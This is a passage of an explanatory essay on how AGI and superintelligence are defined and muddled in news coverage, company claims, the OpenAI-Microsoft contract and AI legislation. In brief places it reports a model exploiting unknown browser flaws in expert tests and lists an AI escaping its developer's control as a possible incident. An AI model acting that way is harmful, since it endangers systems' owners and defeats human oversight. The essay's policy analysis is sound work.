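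Some of the confusion in Gizmodo's coverage came from Murphy and colleagues. They attribute forecasts of "human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029" to the heads of AI companies, and their abstract contrasts the panel's forecasts with warnings of imminent superintelligence. They also originally described the 23% as a chance, so a reporter who relied on their summary would naturally have done the same.

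### What company heads have claimed

The statements Gizmodo collected look more different once we separate human-level from superhuman AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has since gone further and twice claimed that AGI already exists.

| Speaker | When | Claim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Superintelligence, if it covers nearly all tasks by a clear margin |
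| Elon Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030 | Well above the best individual |
| Dario Amodei | Early 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Between a typical person and superintelligence |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | AGI probably before January 2029 | AGI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 | Superintelligence is "in sight" | Superintelligence, with no date |
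| Jensen Huang | March 2026 | AGI has already been achieved | AGI |
| Jensen Huang | September 6, 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | AGI |

Amodei's date is about two years earlier than Altman's, and he also expects a higher level of ability, so the gap between their forecasts is probably larger than two years. His forecast still falls short of superintelligence, because the best specialists could outperform a machine that is only better than "almost all humans". It would be near the 99th percentile on the Levels of AGI grid.

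Musk's first deadline has passed, and very few of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that superintelligence exists. His two forecasts also imply a gap of several years between a machine that surpasses any one person and a machine that surpasses everyone together. Describing both forecasts as "superintelligence by 2030" hides that gap.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has twice claimed that AGI has been achieved, the first time on a podcast. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that recent research papers conclude that nobody has built AGI. TechSpot (2026) notes that Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time and the release of OpenAI's Astra the second. Popularity is weak evidence for AGI, since huge numbers of people also use narrow tools.

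Huang also has a financial interest in the answer. According to Fortune (2026), his September post said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether this gave Huang an incentive to declare AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Huang's interest is a good reason to check his claim, but doesn't make it false. The bigger problem is that he provided little to check. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions".

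### Whether Astra's test score showed AGI

The dispute had begun three days earlier, when OpenAI released Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The score depended heavily on the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7% with its standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The 99.9% came from a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning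 effort set to none.

It is fair to say that Astra also surpassed the human level on these games when it used the more helpful harness. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The median excluded people who failed the level, so it was probably a somewhat higher standard than a typical person's performance.

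ARC Prize nevertheless concluded that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and just as efficiently. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

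To infer AGI from the score, we would have to assume that a system that learns these games efficiently can learn most other things efficiently too. This assumption has some support. The games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the score is better evidence of general learning than an exam that a model could pass largely from memory. ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation.

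But other results make the assumption doubtful. The Next Web reports that Astra and its predecessor both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. A large improvement in general learning should probably have raised that score, unless the index mostly rewards knowledge and skills that the older model already had. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it. If clearing the games were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with that harness would qualify as well.

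Skill at one kind of difficult problem has also been a poor guide to skill at these games. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, puzzled OpenAI because that model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra's result impressive. He still expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, a prediction that only tests on such tasks can settle.

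News reports gave readers different standards for judging the claim. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, defines AGI as a system "equally as intelligent as humans". The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived'* describes AI that can do intellectual tasks "on par with or beyond" a human, which could mean anything from a typical person's ability to superintelligence. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, AGI means AI that can learn and reason like humans. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to this last definition because it measures how efficiently a system learns, but it is much less informative about whether AI can do most intellectual work.

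### Mistakes in opposite directions

Treating success at a narrow task as proof of general ability makes AI look more capable than it is. The Next Web states that OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". If so, OpenAI made this mistake, though Brockman's reported remarks don't rest on any single test and OpenAI published results in many fields. The test's name encourages the mistake, and Marcus pointed out that success on ARC-AGI is not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". A company that trusted Astra to run its supply chain because it had mastered some puzzle games would be repeating the mistake of inferring general intelligence from skill at chess.

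The reverse mistake is to assume that a system without general ability can't be dangerous or economically important. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, yet OpenAI classed it as its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. In expert tests without the usual safeguards, Astra used previously unknown vulnerabilities to run its own code in well-protected browsers. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the danger it reported does not depend on whether Astra is also good at unrelated tasks. Marcus avoided this mistake, doubting that Astra was AGI and worrying about new risks in the same post.

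The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 its experts gave AI a 70% chance of having an impact at least as large as electricity's by 2040. That total combines a 35% chance of an impact comparable to electricity's, a 24% chance of one comparable to agriculture's, and an 11% chance of an even larger one. The same panel did not expect AGI until around the middle of the century. A reader who learned only the AGI date might conclude that the experts expected little from AI before then.

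People can also demand superhuman ability before they call a system AGI. Business Today reports that Marcus judged Astra against ten requirements for AGI, taken from his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and found that it met only one or two. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, says that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. A bet about how far AI will get can reasonably include very hard tasks, but the whole list is less reasonable as a definition of AGI, since a system could match a typical person at nearly everything and still fail most of the requirements.

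A headline can raise the standard for human-level AI in the same way. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports the large survey of AI researchers described in the previous section. The researchers' 2047 date was for HLMI, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. Readers could easily conclude that AI will not match a typical person at most tasks until about 2047, but the researchers were not asked about that milestone.

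### The case for loose usage

Specialists mix the terms too, so it seems unfair to expect reporters and the public to keep them apart. In December 2023, Metaculus forecasts put weak AGI in October 2026, superintelligence about two years after that, and AGI in August 2032. Anyone going by the labels would have expected superintelligence nearly four years before AGI. The forecasts came from separate questions with different tests for AGI, but readers would have had to look up the tests to know that. A reporter who chose one definition would be taking a side in an argument that researchers haven't settled.

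The exact threshold for AGI may not matter much when people have the same milestone in mind. Brockman wrote, in a post quoted by Business Today, that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". When companies release new models every few months, people who disagree about which one was the first AGI may disagree by less than a year. The definition matters more when one person means a machine with a typical adult's range of abilities and another means a machine that beats every specialist, since years or decades could separate the two.

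Loose usage is easiest to defend for someone who expects a short gap between human-level and superhuman AI, because confusing the two forecasts then makes little difference. Even Gizmodo's comparison would then be largely sound. If AGI by the end of 2029 always led to superintelligence by the end of 2030, the panel's low expectations for rapid progress would also imply that AGI by 2029 was unlikely, and Altman and the experts really would disagree.

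However, Gizmodo didn't say it was assuming a short gap, and the typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys thought a gap of less than two years was unlikely. Readers who share that view, or who have no opinion about the gap, can't use the panel's 23% to judge Altman's forecast.

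## What the confusion does to policy

A law or contract that confuses human-level AI with superintelligence can apply its duties to the wrong systems for years. Every such rule needs a trigger, the condition that brings it into force. Companies and lawmakers have tried three kinds of trigger for advanced AI: skill in one dangerous field, human-level general ability, and superintelligence.

### Skill in one dangerous field

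Astra's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity comes from the Preparedness Framework, a safety policy OpenAI wrote for itself. A model reaches that level, roughly, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic has two comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it would significantly help better-resourced teams make new weapons that could do far more damage.

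These thresholds apply whether or not a model is an AGI, so OpenAI could classify Astra without settling whether Brockman was right about it. CB-1 depends on how much more an untrained person can do with the model than without it, so a model can meet it without outperforming experts. A model that is worse at biology than a good virologist could still make a large difference to someone who knows no biology. AlphaFold, by contrast, is superhuman at predicting protein structures, but a novice who has the structure of a protein is still very far from having a weapon.

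A capability threshold for a single field can catch a dangerous system long before anyone agrees that the system is human-level. But such thresholds don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list, and they can miss a system that falls just short of every threshold but combines moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and planning. They also don't help with unemployment.

The companies do most of the measuring, because they have the models without the usual safeguards. Cyber skill is the easier case, since testers can point a model at real software and see whether the attack works. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so testers give them harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and compare people who have the model with people who don't. Small trials of this kind can easily be inconclusive. Suppose that 5 of 50 volunteers succeed without the model and 10 of 50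 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, from 10% to 20%, but the margin of error on that 10-point difference is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points. The trial can't rule out that the model made no difference, and somebody still has to decide whether to release it.

heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary US government scheme in which the National Security Agency will test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which are advanced enough to count as "frontier" models. Developers can ask in advance how the agency is likely to classify a model they are still building. Companies will find it harder to train their models to pass a secret test, but outside researchers can't check whether it measures the right things.

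Some rules don't need a capability threshold. The order that set up this scheme, published in the Federal Register, also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, whether the AI is a simple script or a superintelligence. But this rule requires a person to prosecute, and there may not be one if a system breaks in without anyone having asked it to.

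### AGI in a contract

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, contained the best-known rule that depended on AGI. Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology from Microsoft. In September 2026, Brockman said he believed the company had reached AGI. Under the original terms, the same judgment by the board would have excluded that technology from Microsoft's licence.

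A later agreement reportedly added a financial test. Physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human cites leaked documents that defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. News reports in December 2024 described the figure as profit, which is a much harder test, since a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money. Accountants could check either version, but neither measures what a system can do. A narrow program that excelled at choosing advertisements might pass, while a system that matched people at everything would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

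In October 2025 the two companies changed the terms so that an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI, which took the final decision away from the company that stood to gain from it. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI, and with one as loose as the charter's, two honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts on Astra. In April 2026 the companies, which had billions of dollars at stake, revised the deal again and replaced the AGI trigger with a date. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so no panel has to decide when they end.

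*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests asking five things about any definition of AGI: who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. In the original contract, OpenAI's board had the power to certify that a system met the definition, and OpenAI stood to benefit. The paper compares such arrangements to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. An author with a stake in a definition can still write a good one, as the paper accepts, but that stake is a reason to have someone else apply it.

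Governments that used AGI as a trigger would run into the same difficulties. Suppose a law extends unemployment benefits once AGI exists. If AI displaced millions of programmers and call-centre workers but still failed at most other jobs, the law would not help them. A trigger based on employment figures, which statistical agencies already collect, would work better. An AGI trigger makes more sense when the concern is the breadth of AI's abilities, for example if a machine could take over most of the jobs displaced workers might move to.

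The European Union's AI Act shows that a law can regulate models by their breadth without mentioning the human level. Its rules for "general-purpose" models apply to those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, but a regulator can check it without deciding whether the model is an AGI.

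### Bans on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description is close to Bostrom's and specifies which humans the AI must outperform and on which tasks. It clearly excludes both a chess engine and an assistant about as capable as a typical person.

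Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. The bill appears to reach further than the Statement. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* summarises its definition as AI that "surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields" or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. As summarised, the definition uses "most" fields rather than the Statement's "essentially all", and it doesn't specify which humans or require a significant margin. If a court took "human cognitive abilities" to mean those of a typical adult, the ban would cover human-level AI.

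The second half of the definition sets a different kind of test. A system that could design a sufficiently lethal virus might be able to destroy humanity even if it could not write a decent letter. It would be a superintelligence under the bill but not in the ordinary sense of the word. There are good reasons to ban such a system, but they do not depend on whether it is smarter than people.

Breaches can bring fines, up to 20 years in prison for individuals who act recklessly, or a 10-year ban from the industry. Developers facing these penalties need to know in advance what the law forbids. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague to follow. Neither the House nor the Senate version has left committee, so Congress can still change the wording.

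Any ban on developing superintelligence also has a problem of timing. Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before it exists, and once it does, the ban has failed. The bill deals with this by restricting systems that could help to create superintelligence, and by pausing the development of all advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has made safety rules. "Advanced" generally means that training used at least 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate this before it starts. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the threshold after

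10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days.

Computing power is a rough proxy for ability. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given standard to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the threshold. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold each year, which could solve this if the adjustments kept pace. The ban in the bill's title concerns a future system, but the bill's most immediate effect would be to pause work on current models that are nowhere near superintelligence. The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered by the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released.

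Whether to pause current systems to prevent superintelligence depends a great deal on how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be. If human-level AI could become superintelligent within months, a ban that applied only above the human level would probably come too late. If the gap is likely to be ten years or more, lawmakers could allow human-level AI under ordinary safety rules and ban only more capable systems.

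### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has almost nothing to do with superintelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four duties. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of overseeing all this. These duties apply in full to the models companies are training and deploying now, whether or not a company expects to build a superintelligence, and building one would add no further duties.

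Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that "super intelligence" in the Accord "refers broadly to AI". The subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the document much better. Apart from its name, the Accord is weak because it is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies how to test the models.

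The executive order that President Trump signed the same day uses "Super Intelligence" in two senses. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order's first section justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but its third section applies the name to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* sets out that definition, which covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The name therefore covers even a chess engine such as Stockfish in federal documents, because Stockfish has the objective of winning and makes decisions that affect a virtual chessboard.

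For now, this changes little in law. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) expects the new definition to matter more. The President's science adviser had to propose one by late November, but the order doesn't require him to publish it, and only Congress can enact it. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in existing laws with a narrower term that covered only frontier systems, those laws could stop covering ordinary software. For example, a law that requires agencies to disclose when they use AI to decide benefit claims might no longer apply to a simple scoring program, even though the program could deny benefits to as many people as before.

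The new word may also spread to company documents. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump said over the Thanksgiving weekend that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. He did not announce a rule. If one followed, an investor who read that a company faced "risks from Super Intelligence" couldn't tell whether the risks came from a spam filter or from a machine more capable than all the company's staff.

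The White House uses "super intelligence" in the same broad way in its talks with China. Its fact sheet on the September summit between Trump and Xi, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China described the channel as being for incidents related to artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, said that China respected the American wording, which is not a promise to adopt it.

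The agreements the two governments had reached by November also concerned present systems. Before leaving for that month's summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the summit he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these undertakings depends on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though the two governments may well discuss it at some point, and human control of weapons would matter even more if it existed.

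VOA's article also shows how hard it has become to follow the debate. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, writes in the first sentence that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI". It then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field; Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to ban artificial superintelligence; and Trump, who calls superintelligence "almost completely good". Wang and Ansari mean a machine that doesn't exist yet, whereas Trump uses the word for AI in general. Readers could easily think Trump was rejecting Wang's warning, though he may have been talking about something else.

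### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, avoids "human level" as a threshold. In Keep the Future Human, he uses "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and calls weaker general systems "human-competitive" or "expert-competitive". No human meets his standard for full AGI. A ban on AGI that used his definition would therefore allow many systems that a ban based on DeepMind's median-human definition would forbid.

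Aguirre proposes that regulators consider three properties of a system together: autonomy (how far it can pursue goals without supervision), generality, and intelligence (how well it performs its tasks). AlphaFold is highly skilled but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He thinks the danger is greatest when a system is strong in all three, because it can replace people instead of helping them and is hardest to control.

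Aguirre's rules become stricter as the properties add up. A system weak in all three would need no special permission. One strong in a single property would face rules that depend on its use, and one strong in two would need registration and independent safety audits. A developer would need government approval before training a system strong in all three. Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train and run any system until countries agreed to lift the cap. One advantage is that a developer can lower the risk by leaving out one of the properties, for example by selling a highly capable but narrow tool for drug design.

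Autonomy is the most awkward of the three to regulate, because it depends partly on the harness. A customer can take a chatbot that only answers questions and connect it to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out. The model is the same one the regulator approved, but the system is now much more autonomous. A regulator could test each model with the most capable harness available, but somebody may build a better one a month later.

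The scheme also needs a cutoff for "strong". Suppose a regulator scores each property from 0 to 10 and counts 7 or more as strong. A system that scores 7, 7 and 7 faces the strictest rules, while one that scores 10, 10 and 6 faces lighter rules, though it may well be more dangerous. Multiplying the scores would rank the second system higher, at 600 against 343, but the regulator would have to defend its scale for each property. For intelligence and generality, that again means choosing which humans to compare the system with, on which tasks and at what cost.

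Another objection is that a narrow system can be extremely dangerous. A program that only designed pathogens would be strong in only one of Aguirre's three properties. His rules for such systems depend on how they are used, which partly answers the objection, but the regulator would then be relying on something very like Anthropic's thresholds. The three properties seem most useful for deciding which general systems need close attention, and work best alongside rules for particular dangers.

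### One ban applied to four systems

Suppose a legislature bans "AI that exceeds human ability" without defining the phrase. The table shows which of four systems the ban would cover under three readings: the AI beats the best human at some task, beats a typical adult at most cognitive tasks, or beats all humans by a clear margin at nearly every cognitive task. One of the systems, a general assistant, is hypothetical and is slightly better than the median adult at 60% of cognitive tasks. The last column applies a threshold like OpenAI's Critical cyber level in place of the ban.

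| System | Best human, some task | Typical adult, most tasks | All humans, nearly every task | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| AlphaFold | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Language model with Astra's cyber skill | Banned | Disputed | Allowed | Covered |
| Human-level general assistant | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Depends on its cyber skill |

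The first reading bans all four, along with every pocket calculator. No court is likely to apply the ban to calculators, but AlphaFold is a more serious case. Researchers use it to study diseases and look for drugs, and a laboratory's lawyers could reasonably worry about a law that literally forbids that work. The first reading covers the language model and the assistant for the trivial reason that either could draft a page faster than any person.

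On the second reading, the ban exempts the game-playing and protein systems but covers the general assistant, which might be no better at hacking than an ordinary adult. The cyber-capable model might also be exempt, if experts convinced a court that it still fails at too many everyday tasks. A legislature worried mainly about cyberattacks would then have banned the assistant, which is less dangerous than the cyber-capable model. A legislature worried about mass unemployment might have wanted to ban the assistant.

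The third reading allows everything on the list. Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence could accept that, because they want to keep useful tools and stop something that doesn't exist yet. But a minister who told the public that the law had dealt with dangerous AI would be wrong, since the language model could still attack a hospital.

A small change to a system can also reverse the result. If an update made the assistant slightly worse than the median adult at a fifth of the tasks, it would be ahead at only 40% of them, and the second reading would allow it, even though the update would hardly change how useful or dangerous it was. Any sharp cutoff, such as a speed limit or a voting age, produces cases like this. Lawmakers accept such cases when the cutoff measures something closely related to the harm. For cyberattacks, hacking skill meets that condition, but an average over most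 cognitive tasks does not.

### The case for defining the term later

Broad terms can help people agree. In 1992 governments signed a treaty to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without saying how much warming was dangerous. If they had insisted on a number, they might well have had no treaty. They kept meeting, and in 2015 they agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2°C.

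AI policy could develop in the same way. The Chinese spokesperson quoted by Al Bayan suggested that countries seek consensus as the technology changes, and China would have been foolish to lose an emergency channel in an argument about its name. The companies that signed the Accord promised to meet regularly to update their standards, and the Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Arnold & Porter add that voluntary standards can gain force without legislation, for example when customers write them into contracts or courts treat them as the standard of care. A definition fixed in 2026 could also be out of date by 2028.

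A broad definition of superintelligence is safer for an incident channel between the American and Chinese governments. If an American company's AI system broke into a Chinese power grid, both governments would want to talk immediately, whether or not the system was more intelligent than people. Under a strict definition, nobody would have had a reason to use the channel so far.

The argument for leaving definitions until later is weaker for the bans. The governments that signed the climate treaty disagreed about how much warming was dangerous, but they all knew the subject was greenhouse gases. With "superintelligence", people disagree about the subject itself. Two politicians could both promise to "control superintelligence", one meaning audits of today's chatbots and the other a prohibition on future machines, and they would discover the difference only when they wrote the law. Waiting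 to define the term also matters more when a rule carries prison sentences, because developers have to obey it from the first day.

Even the US-China channel for AI incidents will eventually need more detailed rules. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a report from a Greek technology magazine, notes that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The two governments could settle both questions without agreeing on what superintelligence is. A short list of incidents would be enough, such as an AI system attacking the other country's critical infrastructure or escaping its developer's control.
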